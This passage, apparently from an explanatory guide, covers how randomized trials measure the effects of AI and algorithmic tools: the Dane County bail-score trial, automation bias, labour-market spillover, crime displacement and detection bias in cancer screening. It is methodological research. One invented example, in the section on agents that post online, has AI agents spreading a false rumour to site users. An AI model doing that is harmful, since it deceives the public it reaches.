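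A useful score should lead to more detention in the preventable group and less in the safe group. In the risky group, detention would not prevent the crime, so the score's proper effect depends on how burdensome detention is. (The risky group exists because people can pay cash bail and leave, and because a few committed crimes in custody.) Imai and colleagues assume there is no fourth group of people who offend only if detained, but they concede that this assumption might fail if paying bail leaves someone short of money.

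Nobody can tell which group a particular defendant belongs to, but the trial still contains some information about each one. Only preventable defendants change their behaviour in response to the decision. If showing the score reduces crime, the judge must therefore have detained more of them:

change in detention of preventable defendants = fall in crime / share who are preventable

This is the same division as for the complier effect, except that the trial does not measure the denominator, which is the share of defendants who are preventable. Since that share cannot be negative, the data still show the direction of the change. If 10% of defendants were preventable, the 0.7-point fall in crime would mean that the share of them the judge detained rose by 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 40 points.

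To get more precise estimates, Imai and colleagues assumed that their data included everything that affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. This is doubtful, because the judge sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family, which the data do not include. When they allowed for a moderate amount of such hidden information, the results changed little, though the estimates for women became very uncertain.

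They estimated that 67% of defendants were safe with respect to missing court, 13% were preventable and 20% were risky. Showing the judge the score had little overall effect on decisions in any group. There was weak evidence that it made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and harsher towards the riskier men, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. It had no clear effect on racial differences. The data included only 400 women. The judge set cash bail for 21% of them without the score and 16% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

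A summary by Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) of *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* gives the final results for the whole trial. They confirm that the score moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, for example, 45% got a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. Yet new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly. The share of cases with a new crime was 28% with the score and 27% without it.

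Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. First, the score may not have predicted risk well in Dane County, since defendants scored as likely to miss court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. Second, bail itself may have little effect, since they estimate that it changes the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants.

If the second explanation is right, the trial had almost no chance of detecting a benefit. The score changed the judge's agreement in about 6% of cases, and bail makes a difference to about 5% of people. Unless the score changed decisions about those people in particular, both would apply in only about 0.3% of cases. A trial would need roughly 350,000 hearings in each group to detect a change in crime that small. The trial shows only that any effect on crime was too small for it to detect, although Griffin and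 colleagues conclude that the score "simply had no effect".

### The judge, the score, or both

Ben-Michael and colleagues asked whether the judge made better decisions with the score and whether relying on the score alone would have led to better decisions. They defined a correct decision by what the defendant would do after release on a signature bond. Setting cash bail for someone who would have behaved is a false positive, and releasing someone who goes on to offend is a false negative.

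Only the second kind of error is visible. When the judge sets cash bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done on a signature bond, a difficulty known as the selective labels problem. Random assignment gets around it for the comparison between the judge with and without the score. In each group,

false positives = everyone who would have behaved − those who were released and did behave

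The first term on the right is unknown, but randomization makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance differences, so it cancels when one group's errors are subtracted from the other's. The difference in false positives then depends only on released defendants, whose behaviour is on record.

Showing the judge the score did not significantly change the total number of errors or the number of either kind. In Imai and colleagues' earlier version of the data, with new crime as the outcome, the judge made about 1.7 fewer errors per 100 cases when shown the score, give or take about 7. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who adjusted for defendants' characteristics, describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the raw counts do not rule out a worthwhile improvement.

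No defendant in the trial had bail set by the algorithm alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out the best and worst results the algorithm could have had. The judge did not see the score in 943 cases. In 195 of them, the judge released a defendant for whom the PSA recommended bail, so the defendant's behaviour is known. In another 89, the judge set bail and the PSA recommended release, so what the defendant would have done if released is unknown. The judge and the PSA agreed in the remaining cases.

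A rough calculation shows how this can settle the question. About 5% of released defendants committed a violent crime. If that rate applied to the 195, the PSA would have been right in about 10 of those cases and the judge in about 185. Even if none of the other 89 would have committed a violent crime, the PSA would have been right in at most about 99 of the disputed cases, far fewer than the judge. For new crimes of any kind, the rate is about 30%, so the PSA would have been right in about 58 of the 195 cases and the judge in about 137. The 89 unknown cases could then determine which was right more often.

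The full analysis, which used each defendant's actual outcome, came to similar conclusions. Following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did for all three outcomes, and to significantly more errors overall for violent crime. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge, with significantly more false positives. The researchers told it to act as a Dane County judge and gave it the same facts that go into the PSA, but not the police officer's account or the lawyers' arguments. Llama 3 is also long out of date, so its result is weak evidence of what a current model could do.

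How bad the PSA looks depends on how much weight each kind of error is given. For violent crime, the data clearly show the judge doing better than the PSA if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a violent crime. Many people would consider unnecessary bail much less bad than that. At one-tenth, for instance, the data don't show that either does better. The PSA's harshness is also partly a policy choice, because the formula that turns the scores into a recommendation reflects local policies and values. A more lenient formula using the same scores might have done better.

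Both papers assume that the score affected defendants only through the bail decision. But the prosecution and defence also received it, so a defence lawyer could have told a client about it. The recommendation also covered how closely to supervise people after release, which neither analysis takes into account.

### Overrides can be useful

In Dane County, agreeing with the recommendation more often would not have been an improvement in itself, because people who override a tool may have information it lacks. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of this in records of 5,269 meetings with students in the MAAPS advising programme at Georgia State University. After each meeting, advisers ticked what they had done on a list of 20 actions, such as suggesting career counselling or correcting a schedule.

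The researchers tested whether an adviser's choice of action was related to how the student later did, after accounting for facts that an algorithm could have known, such as school grades. Any remaining relationship suggests that the adviser was acting on information the algorithm could not have known. Five of the 20 actions showed such a relationship, and they made up about two-thirds of the actions advisers took. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, family circumstances and career plans.

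This is suggestive evidence that advisers added something of their own. With 20 actions to test, one or two could pass by chance. Schechtman and colleagues also show that passing is necessary for expertise but does not prove it, since an adviser could correctly sense that a student was in trouble and then do something useless. The advisers' risk predictions were no longer available, so the study cannot measure how often advisers overrode them.

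### A judge who sees the score in half the cases

Spillover between one judge's cases could also distort the results. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume there is none, and say that using only first arrests makes this assumption more credible. That restriction does prevent a defendant's earlier hearing from affecting a later one, but the judge may still come to treat the score differently after seeing it many times.

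Raji and Liu model three ways in which this could happen. In each, the judge's responsiveness is the probability of adopting the recommendation after initially disagreeing with it:

- **Exposure:** responsiveness rises with the share of past cases in which the judge saw a score.
- **Limited capacity:** responsiveness falls as the judge sees more high-risk warnings, because nobody can act on all of them.
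- **Lost trust:** responsiveness falls as the judge sees the algorithm make more mistakes.

In the simplest exposure model, a judge always adopts the recommendation if scores have appeared in more than a threshold share of past cases, say 60%, and otherwise ignores it. In a trial that shows scores in half the cases, the share soon settles near 50%. The judge may follow a few early scores, when the share can exceed 60% by chance, but ignores the rest, so the trial finds almost no effect. When the court starts showing scores in every case, the share rises toward 100% and the judge begins adopting every recommendation. If the judge's own view differs from the recommendation in 30% of cases, as it did in Dane County, the score then changes 30% of all decisions. The trial's comparison of cases with and without scores was correct, but the judge behaves differently at rollout.

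Dane County's judge cannot have had such a sharp threshold, because the score did change some decisions during the trial. It is more plausible that adoption rises gradually with exposure. Suppose the judge adopts 10% of the recommendations that conflict with the judge's own view when the judge has no past exposure to the score, and 60% with full exposure. In the half-and-half trial, the judge would adopt 35% of them, so the score would change 10.5% of the decisions in which it appeared. At rollout, it would change 18%.

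Limited capacity has the opposite effect. If the judge follows half the recommendations at first but becomes less responsive as warnings accumulate, a trial that shows half the warnings will overstate the AI's effect when the judge receives them all. Lost trust would lead to the same error if the judge finds out about the AI's mistakes. That is difficult in bail hearings, because a defendant kept in jail cannot prove a prediction wrong. A trial could therefore overstate or understate the effect, and the headline result does not show which.

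Imai and colleagues tested for spillover by reshuffling the order of cases with and without scores to see whether the actual order mattered. Raji and Liu point out that this test cannot detect the exposure effect, because half the cases have scores in any order and the judge's average exposure stays the same. The test could detect a more immediate reaction, such as a judge being stricter right after seeing a high score.

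Raji and Liu also simulated what might have happened in Dane County with several judges. Under the exposure model, giving all the scores to one judge instead of splitting them evenly between two changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The simulation shows how much the design could matter if judges behave as the model assumes, but it isn't evidence that they do.

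Soon afterwards, Dane County switched from printing the score for half of eligible defendants in custody to printing it for all of them. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that the change would start on 3 January 2020, four years before the final results. The trial cannot show whether the judge's response to the score changed after that, because there was no longer a comparison group.

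One solution is to randomize twice, first assigning judges to see scores in none, half or all of their cases, and then choosing which cases come with scores for the judges assigned half. Comparing judges who always see scores with judges who never do gives the effect of a full rollout. A court with only one judge at these hearings cannot use this design.

### Four effects of repeated use

People who use a tool for months may develop automation bias and accept its advice even when it is wrong. They may instead develop alert fatigue and ignore its warnings even when they are right, or they may learn when to trust it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials in which somebody used the algorithm more than once, and found that only 51 examined whether the effect changed with repeated use.

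They propose measuring four effects. Imagine four groups of doctors in the sixth month of a trial (the percentages are invented):

| Doctors' history with the tool | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Have it for the first time this month | 86% |
| Have had it since the first month | 83% |
| Had it until last month | 77% |

The global effect compares doctors who have always had the tool with doctors who never have, and here it is +3 points. The immediate effect, +6 points, is what the tool does for a first-time user. The habituation effect, −3 points, is the difference between long-time and first-time users. The skilling effect compares doctors who have just lost the tool with doctors who never had it. It is also −3 points, so the doctors who lost the tool have become worse at working alone.

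The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, here 6 − 3 = 3. A hospital that knew only the total would conclude that the tool helps a little. If it also knew the two parts, it could try to preserve the initial benefit, perhaps with refresher training or by showing the tool only where it helps most. If the immediate effect were negative and the habituation effect positive, it would make more sense to train doctors before they used the tool on patients. But automation bias and alert fatigue can both make a benefit fade, so Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviewing users.

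They also calculated the error in a trial that randomizes individual decisions, as the Dane County trial did. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time and appears in half the cases. If constant use would eventually raise a person's agreement with the tool by 20 points through automation bias, a long trial would underestimate the global effect by 6 points. With alert fatigue, the trial would overestimate the effect, because people who see the tool in only half their cases encounter fewer of its mistakes.

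Automation bias makes decisions better in this model because Wang and Baiocchi assume the tool is just as accurate when the person disagrees with it as when they agree. An 80% accurate tool is then worth following in every dispute. But experts are likely to disagree more often when the tool has missed something, as the advisers at Georgia State may have done, and growing deference would then do more harm than the model implies.

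### Giving the tool and taking it away

Wang and Baiocchi propose a design they call a stepped double wedge to measure all four effects. An ordinary stepped wedge trial introduces an intervention to different people at different times until everyone has it. The double version also takes the tool away from some people at different times, while others keep it throughout or never receive it.

Suppose a five-month trial has 100 doctors. Under Wang and Baiocchi's formula, which minimizes the worst-case error across the four effects, about 15 doctors would never have the tool and 12 would have it throughout. About 42 would start without it and get it in month two, three, four or five. The remaining 30 would start with it and lose it in one of those months.

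In month three, the researchers can make all four comparisons. They measure the immediate effect by comparing doctors who receive the tool that month with doctors who have not had it yet. They measure the habituation effect by comparing doctors who have had it since the start with the new users. They measure the skilling effect by comparing doctors who lose it that month with doctors who have not had it yet. They measure the global effect by comparing doctors who have had it since the start with doctors who have not had it at all.

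This reduces precision. In month two, about 83 of the 100 doctors contribute to the estimate of the global effect, but by month five only the 27 who never changed group do. A simpler trial, with 50 doctors always using the tool and 50 never using it, would keep all 100 in the estimate until the end. The double wedge would need about 3.7 times as many doctors to match the simpler trial's precision in the last month.

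Whether the double wedge is worthwhile depends on how much behaviour changes. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of automation bias, when past use had a strong influence, the double wedge needed at least 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomizing each decision. When the influence was weak, it needed about 3,700. For alert fatigue, it needed more than 5,800 even when the influence was strong. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers. Most trials of that size would do better to assign each person to one condition throughout, which avoids mixing assisted and unassisted cases but cannot estimate the other three effects.

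The design also assumes that people do not change their behaviour in anticipation. A doctor who knows that the tool will disappear next month might practise without it, which would hide a loss of skill. The skilling effect is measured by comparing doctors right after the tool is withdrawn, so it may reflect a temporary disruption that would fade within weeks.

### Do people lose skills?

The evidence that AI erodes skills is recent and limited. Wang and Baiocchi cite two studies that raise the concern. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in an observational study at several centres, warn that doctors who perform colonoscopies risk losing skill after exposure to AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI assistance makes people less persistent and hurts their performance when they work alone.

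The colonoscopy study is closer to what hospitals care about, since it concerns working doctors. But without random assignment, a decline after AI arrives could also come from a change in patients or workload. A skilling effect from a double wedge trial would be better evidence, because doctors who never had the tool would face the same changes.

Using an AI can also improve people's skills. The skilling effect would be positive if the Kenyan clinicians kept avoiding red alerts after losing AI Consult. But if the comparison clinicians who had used it before the second trial had come to depend on it, that trial would have overstated its benefit rather than understated it.

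Dependence can also make the comparison impossible to run, because people may refuse to be assigned to work without AI, as some software developers have done.

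## What if giving AI to some people or places affects the others?

A comparison group that works without the AI may still be affected by it. A judge who sees AI scores in half the cases may decide the other half differently. Effects can also pass between people, even if they never meet. Displacement moves a problem elsewhere, as when a burglar avoids a patrolled street and breaks into a house on the next one. Competition matters when the AI helps some people get something scarce, such as a job, a visit from a child protection investigator or a hospital bed. Contagion spreads information or behaviour, as when a nurse who has an AI tool passes on its advice to a colleague who doesn't.

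Displacement and competition usually make a trial overstate the benefit of the AI, because they leave the comparison group worse off. If something useful spreads to the comparison group instead, the trial will understate the benefit. In the larger Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills found that teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups, so the scores don't seem to have drawn investigators away from one group and towards the other.

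### A gain of 20 points and no new jobs

Suppose a town has 100 vacancies and 200 job seekers, and researchers give a randomly chosen half of them an AI tool that improves their job applications. The people with the tool get 60 of the jobs and the people without it get 40. The researchers will report a gain of 20 percentage points. But 100 people found work, as many as would have without the tool.

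To describe what happened, we have to add a second input to potential outcomes, the share p of the market that has the tool. Y(1, p) is the average outcome of people who have the tool, and Y(0, p) is the average outcome of people in the same market who don't. In a market where nobody has the tool, the average is Y(0, 0), which here is 50%.

| Effect | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Y(1, p) − Y(0, p) | 60 − 40 = +20 points |
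| Spillover | Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0) | 40 − 50 = −10 points |
| Total | Y(1, p) − Y(0, 0) | 60 − 50 = +10 points |

The total effect is the sum of the direct and spillover effects. It is the whole change for people who have the tool, compared with a world without it. The change for the average person in the town is

spillover effect + p × direct effect = −10 + 0.5 × 20 = 0.

An ordinary trial estimates only the direct effect. That is the right figure for a job seeker deciding whether to use the tool while half the town is using it. A government considering paying for the tool needs to know how it would change employment across the whole town. If everyone got the tool, 200 people would again compete for 100 jobs on equal terms, and half of them would find work.

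### Randomizing whole towns

Cluster randomization gives the tool to everyone in some towns and to nobody in others. In the example, employment would be 50% in both kinds of town, and the trial would correctly find no effect.

The drawback, as with the invented clinics in the sepsis example, is a loss of precision. The variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of people in each cluster and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two people in the same cluster. With 200 people per town and r = 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.02, or about 5. A trial with 10,000 job seekers in 50 towns would then be as informative as one that randomized 2,000 people individually. If about half the job seekers find work, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points, compared with 2 if all 10,000 had been randomized individually.

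Adding more people in each town hardly helps. When r is 0.02, a town with 200 participants provides as much information as 40 independent people, and a town with 400 provides as much as 45. The limit is 50, whatever the town's size. Adding towns helps much more, but a country has a limited number of them. The towns must also be large or isolated enough to contain the spillover. If people commute, a tool given to one town will affect job seekers in the next, and merging the two into one cluster leaves fewer clusters to randomize.

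### Job counselling in France

A trial in which everyone or no one in a town gets the tool cannot show who gains at whose expense. To study that, researchers can randomize in two stages. They first randomly choose what share of people in each market will get the tool, then randomly choose which people get it. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) used this design to study a job counselling programme in France that did not involve AI.

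The programme was for people under 30 with at least two years of higher education who had been without steady work for six months or more. Private agencies gave each client a personal adviser. The government paid an agency in full only if the client found a job meant to last at least six months and was still employed six months later. Crépon and colleagues sorted 235 local employment areas into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned each area a different share of eligible job seekers to be offered counselling: 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. They then chose at random which eligible job seekers in each area received the offer.

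After eight months, people who were out of work at the start and were offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than others in the same areas. But those others were 2.1 points less likely to have one than people in areas without the programme. Compared with people in areas without the programme, those offered counselling were therefore only 0.4 points more likely to have a long-term job, which is indistinguishable from zero. By 12 months, the difference within areas had disappeared.

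Only 43% of the people offered counselling enrolled. The complier calculation gives a direct effect of 5.7 points for those who did, or 57 jobs per 1,000 participants. Researchers who ignored spillover would have counted all 57 as the programme's gain. Subtracting the 21 jobs that participants would have lost to spillover had they stayed out leaves a gain of 36, assuming spillover would have affected them as much as everyone else. For every 1,000 participants, the same areas had about 2,300 eligible people who did not take part, and about 48 of them missed out on a job because of the programme. That makes a net loss of 12 jobs, although the margin of error easily includes zero.

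Crépon and colleagues explain the result with a model of job search in which θ is the number of vacancies divided by the total search effort of the unemployed. An ordinary job seeker finds work at a rate f(θ), which rises with θ, and a counselled one at a rate e × f(θ), where e is greater than 1. Within one market, the counselled group finds work at e times the rate of the others, whatever happens to θ. If firms respond to better applicants by opening more vacancies, θ stays the same and nobody loses. Otherwise, θ falls and so do everyone's chances of finding work.

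The model predicts more displacement in a weak economy, where there are fewer jobs than applicants, and the data fit this prediction. In depressed areas after the 2008 recession began, the spillover on long-term employment was −7.7 points, while elsewhere it was close to zero. The direct effect on participants was also larger in the depressed areas, at 14.5 points compared with 3.6. An ordinary trial would therefore have made the programme look most effective in the areas where it did the most harm to others.

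The evidence for displacement is only suggestive. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level. It appeared among men but not women, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain. The loss also did not clearly grow with the share of eligible people treated. That may be because eligible people made up only about 19% of young job seekers, so raising the share from 25% to 75% changed the treatment of fewer than one in ten young job seekers. The researchers also had no data on the other 81%, some of whom may have lost jobs too.

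### When an algorithm advises everyone

Job counselling requires staff, which limits how many people can get it. An algorithm can advise a whole country at almost no extra cost, but if it gives similar people similar advice, they may all apply for the same jobs. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* on all 92,098 people receiving unemployment benefits in Denmark in March 2019.

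Benefit recipients had to log in to a government website every week, and the researchers varied what they saw there. Some saw the number of nearby vacancies in the occupations they had listed. Others saw suggestions for new occupations, which the algorithm chose from those that unemployed people with similar backgrounds had most often moved into. A third group saw both, and the comparison group saw only general information about the site. Nobody got advice in 10 of Denmark's 98 municipalities, while about 60% of job seekers got it in 44 municipalities and about 90% in the other 44.

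Where less than half of the job seekers in the surrounding area got advice, either kind of advice raised recipients' hours and earnings by 8.5 to 9.5% over the next year. Where more than three-quarters got it, recipients did no better than the comparison group. In France the people without help seem to have lost out, but in Denmark the losses fell on other people who had received advice, and the comparison group, if anything, benefited slightly. Job application records suggest that the Danish recipients lost out because, in areas with a lot of advice, they applied for occupations in which they faced more competition from one another.

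The Danish result implies that a pilot could succeed and a national rollout still achieve nothing. Altmann and colleagues measured the share of people treated across each municipality and its neighbours. No municipality had a share between 0 and 60%, so the share across one of these areas could generally fall below half only if the area included one of the ten municipalities without advice. The large gains therefore come from people living next to those ten places, which makes this part of the evidence thinner than the size of the trial suggests.

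In *How can AI improve search and matching?* (Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, 2023), the researchers built a machine-learning system for Sweden's largest online job board. It recommends vacancies that people with similar clicking histories have viewed. They randomly assigned which of 1.9 million users saw recommendations and which of 605,000 vacancies could be recommended. They also kept some local markets out of the experiment.

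Randomizing both users and vacancies lets researchers measure congestion directly. Users who saw no recommendations applied equally often to vacancies that were eligible for recommendation and those that weren't, so any lower success with the eligible ones must come from extra competition from users who saw recommendations. The users without recommendations had a 1.5% lower chance, in relative terms, of getting an eligible job. Overall, employment was about 0.7% higher among users who saw recommendations, and congestion reduced this gain very little.

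One reason may be that the Swedish system recommended different vacancies to different people, while the Danish one recommended whole occupations. Another is that the Swedish recommendations increased applications to eligible vacancies by only about 2%, which is too little to crowd anyone out. Recommendations that more people followed might cause more congestion.

Designers of such systems often leave out congestion. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) uses field experiments to design job recommenders that rank vacancies for each person separately, and acknowledges that this may send several people to the same vacancy.

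### School places in New York

Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, tried to prevent the problem. In New York City, eighth-grade students rank high school programmes, and an algorithm assigns each student a place. The city already tells students their chance of admission to each programme, and "High" means at least 99%. The researchers wanted to point students from certain middle schools to good programmes nearby where their chance was "High".

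They first simulated what would happen if the city recommended every suitable programme to every suitable student. If 20% of students followed the advice, only 70% of those who applied to a recommended programme and had not got a place they preferred would get in. Limiting how many students hear about each programme, and spreading the recommendations more evenly, raised that share to 89%. These changes also raised the number who got into a recommended programme from 1,597 to 1,744, with about 10,000 fewer recommendations.

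The city then tried the limited version in a two-stage trial. The researchers randomly assigned middle schools to have none, half or all of their eligible students receive recommendations by email. Of the 444 students assigned to get them, 16.4% applied to a recommended programme and 5.6% got into one. To calculate the same figures for the 822 comparison students, the researchers had to know which programmes the system would have recommended to them. This was hard to determine because each student's recommendations depend on who else is getting them. Chiang and colleagues therefore ran the system again with the two groups swapped. Based on that run, 10.5% of the comparison students applied to a programme they would have been recommended (p = 0.011 for the difference), and 3.3% got into one (p = 0.071).

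No student who received recommendations was rejected by a recommended programme, but that result rests on only 25 students. The researchers kept the trial small to protect families from congestion, so their evidence about large-scale congestion comes from simulation. The number of places also stayed the same, so when a student takes a place in a full programme, another student loses it. Comparing the trial's two groups does not count that loss. Chiang and colleagues estimate that recommendations could safely produce at most 873 matches among 4,982 eligible students. To produce more, the city would have to add places or displace students who had been told their chance of admission was high.

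### Crime on the next street

Labour markets have at least rough borders, but city streets run into one another, so there may be no clean way to divide a city into clusters. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Place-based interventions at scale*, faced this problem in Bogotá, where the city randomized 1,919 streets with security problems. For eight months in 2016, the police increased their time on 756 of these streets from 92 minutes a day to 169. The city also improved services such as lighting and clean-up on 201 streets, some of which also got the extra policing. The experiment used no forecasting algorithm, but a tool that tells police where to patrol could have the same side effects.

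The researchers sorted the untreated streets by their distance from the nearest treated one: under 250 metres, 250 to 500 metres, and over 500 metres. Comparing nearby untreated streets with distant ones shows the spillover, and comparing treated streets with unaffected ones shows the direct effect of treatment.

Some streets are close to so many others in the trial that they will be near a treated street under almost any random assignment. As a result, irregular groups of streets tend to share the same exposure, a problem Blattman and colleagues call "fuzzy clustering". It biases simple comparisons and makes the usual standard errors too small. The researchers therefore simulated the assignment many times and checked how often chance alone produced a result as large as the real one.

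The researchers estimate that the two policies prevented about 100 crimes on the treated streets but that reported crime in the whole city rose by about 800, or 2%. That implies roughly 900 extra crimes nearby, or about one for every 85 of the almost 78,000 streets within 250 metres of the trial, too few to notice on any single street. Neither the fall nor the rise was statistically significant, so the trial does not show that the policies increased crime. But they could rule out a citywide reduction of more than 2 to 3%.

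Property crime and violent crime seem to have responded differently. The estimates are 990 more property crimes and 177 fewer violent crimes. Neither effect is statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them is. This may be because a thief who sees a police officer can easily move to another street, while a fight that an officer prevents may not happen elsewhere. City leaders might accept more property crime in return for less violence, since the estimated fall in violence includes 60 fewer murders and sexual assaults.

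The result is a reason for caution about earlier studies of hot-spot policing. Two reviews of American research had concluded that its benefits spread to nearby streets, but the median study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, too few to detect a small effect on each of many streets. The same caution applies to the Philadelphia trial, where crime did not appear to rebound after the marked cars left.

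### Agents on both sides of the market

The job and school trials tested advice to people, who could ignore it. AI agents can act on their own advice, and they may work for both sides of a transaction. Suppose a buyer and a seller are bargaining over how to divide a gain of $100, and an AI agent is a slightly better negotiator than a person (the figures are invented):

| | Seller has no agent | Seller has an agent |
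|---|---|---|
| Buyer has no agent | Buyer $50, seller $50 | Buyer $40, seller $60 |
| Buyer has an agent | Buyer $60, seller $40 | Buyer $50, seller $50 |

Two trials, one randomizing buyers and the other sellers, would each find that an agent is worth $10 to the person who gets it, whether or not the other side already had agents. Both findings would be right, and everybody would have a good reason to get an agent. But once everybody has one, both sides are back at $50, minus the cost of the agents.

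Randomizing buyers and sellers separately, as the Swedish trial did with users and vacancies, would fill all four cells of the table. The researchers could then add up both sides' gains in each cell. If the sum is always $100, the agents only move money around. If the agents close deals that people would have abandoned, the sum goes up and the agents create value. But a buyer who meets a tough agent can go to another seller, so the cells can affect one another. The researchers therefore also need some markets with no agents.

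AI sales agents raise the same problem. Revenue per visitor, a main outcome of the trial on 100 shopping and booking sites, does not separate new sales from sales that a rival would otherwise have made. This difference matters for the economy, though it hardly matters to the shop that pays for the agent.

If half the applicants use AI agents to send ten times as many applications, employers may read each one less carefully or buy AI to screen them. This would change the odds for the comparison group, who still write their own. Agents built on the same model may also choose the same vacancies, as the Danish job seekers did when they got similar advice. Chiang and colleagues point to a related worry that employers using the same algorithm will all pursue the same candidates.

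With agents that post online, the main danger is contagion between the groups, which can hide most of an effect. Suppose agents spread a false rumour to a randomly chosen half of a site's users, and 20% of them believe it. The other half hear it from friends, and 18% believe it. Without the agents, 10% of users would have believed it. The trial would find a direct effect of 2 percentage points, although the agents raised belief by 10 points in the first group and 8 in the second.

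### When nobody is untouched

In these invented cases, we know Y(0, 0), the outcome in a world without agents. A real trial can estimate it only from people the agents do not reach. There are no such people if everyone who could serve as a comparison competes with agents, trades with them or reads what they write. This is likely for a website with a single national market, and for any agent already on general sale.

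Researchers can still learn something by giving agents to more people in some towns than in others, for example by comparing towns where 70% of people use one with towns where 40% do. To estimate what would happen in a town without agents, they would have to assume that going from 0% to 40% has the same kind of effect as going from 40% to 70%. The Danish trial gives reason to doubt that assumption, because its advice worked well when a small share of people received it but did nothing when a large share did.

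Another option is to switch agents on and off for a whole market on random days, as the Los Angeles police did with their two kinds of map. This works only if the effect of one day has faded by the next. Prices and waiting times may recover overnight, but a job filled one day is no longer open the next, and a person who believed a rumour may still believe it.

Raji and Liu note that researchers have seldom used two-stage trials to study decisions that people make with an algorithm's help. These trials are easiest to run before a product is on general sale, while a government or company can still keep it out of some places, as Denmark did with ten municipalities.

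## Do the recorded outcomes show what really happened?

Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start of a trial, but researchers may still record what happens afterwards more fully or accurately in one group than in the other. An AI tool can affect how well outcomes are recorded as well as the outcomes themselves.

In an invented example, a hospital gives half of its wards an AI tool that checks prescriptions. Over a year, staff in the wards without the tool make 100 medication errors and record 50 of them. Staff in the wards with the tool make only 90, but the tool helps them notice more of their errors, so they record 60% of them, or 54. The trial's data therefore show an 8% increase in errors, even though the tool reduced them by 10%.

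The result is wrong because the tool changed the share of errors that staff recorded, a problem known as detection bias. Incomplete records alone would not have caused it. If staff in both groups had recorded half of their errors, the counts would have been 50 and 45, and the trial would have shown the correct 10% fall. Because the tool did change that share, it would have to prevent more than a sixth of all errors before the recorded number fell. A larger trial would narrow the confidence interval but would not remove the bias.

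Detection bias can also make a tool look better than it is. If staff trusted the tool and stopped double-checking prescriptions, they would find fewer errors even if they were making more.

### Records made by the agency on trial

In policing and welfare, the agency that uses the tool often also produces the outcome data. An arrest, for example, depends on both what the suspect did and where the police were.

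A child protection agency can influence even new reports about a family, which look more independent because teachers, doctors and police officers make them. The agency's actions can affect how often the family meets these people, which partly determines how often it is reported. In the larger Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills found that new reports from the police were 12.5% lower in the group with scores, while those from school staff were 7.6% higher. They give more weight to the police reports because investigators confirm a high share of them, a choice that favours the tool. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.20 for police and 0.47 for school staff), so the contrast could easily be due to chance.

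### Finding cancers and preventing deaths

Cancer screening is meant to prevent deaths, but deaths take a long time to count. *Bias in Meta-Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* cites an American lung screening trial that followed more than 50,000 people for over seven years and found a 20% fall in lung cancer deaths. Researchers therefore often use a surrogate outcome, an easily measured result that stands in for the one that matters.

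The number of cancers found is easy to measure but can be misleading because of overdiagnosis, the detection of a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms in the patient's lifetime. In a false positive, by contrast, further tests show no cancer. Overdiagnosed patients may go through surgery or radiotherapy that cannot help them, yet a trial that measures success by cancers detected will count their cases as successes. EBSCO, a medical publisher, cites an estimate that 15.4% of the cancers found by screening with mammograms every two years are overdiagnosed.

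In MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, 23 of the 76 extra cancers in the AI group were in situ, meaning they had not invaded the surrounding tissue, and many such cancers never do. However, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade, the type most likely to progress.

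A recent trial of a blood test for many types of cancer shows how much can depend on the choice of surrogate. Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*, randomized 142,250 people in England to have their blood tested once a year for three years or to receive only the usual care. Doctors grade cancers from stage I to stage IV, the most advanced. The first row of the table covers all cancers, and the others cover the 12 types that the researchers had chosen in advance:

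| Outcome | With the blood test | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a cancer found by screening | 1,173 | 290 | About four times as many |
| Stage I or II cancers | 647 | 559 | +16% |
| People with stage III or IV cancer | 706 | 688 | +3% |
| Stage IV cancers | 341 | 394 | −14% |

The trial found no benefit on its primary outcome, stage III and IV cancers combined (95% interval from 8% lower to 14% higher), although the test looks successful in the first two rows. The fall in stage IV cancers is encouraging, but an increase in stage III cancers offset it.

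The group with the blood test also had 237 more people diagnosed with cancer overall. The test may have found cancers that will appear later in the other group, or cancers that would never have caused trouble. Sasieni and colleagues say they cannot yet tell which from their data, but they consider earlier detection more likely. They point out that in earlier case-control studies, patients with positive tests survived about as long as cancer patients in general, whereas overdiagnosed patients should live longer. But such studies start with people already known to have cancer, so they would include few of the cancers that only the blood test would find.

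### When follow-up ends too soon

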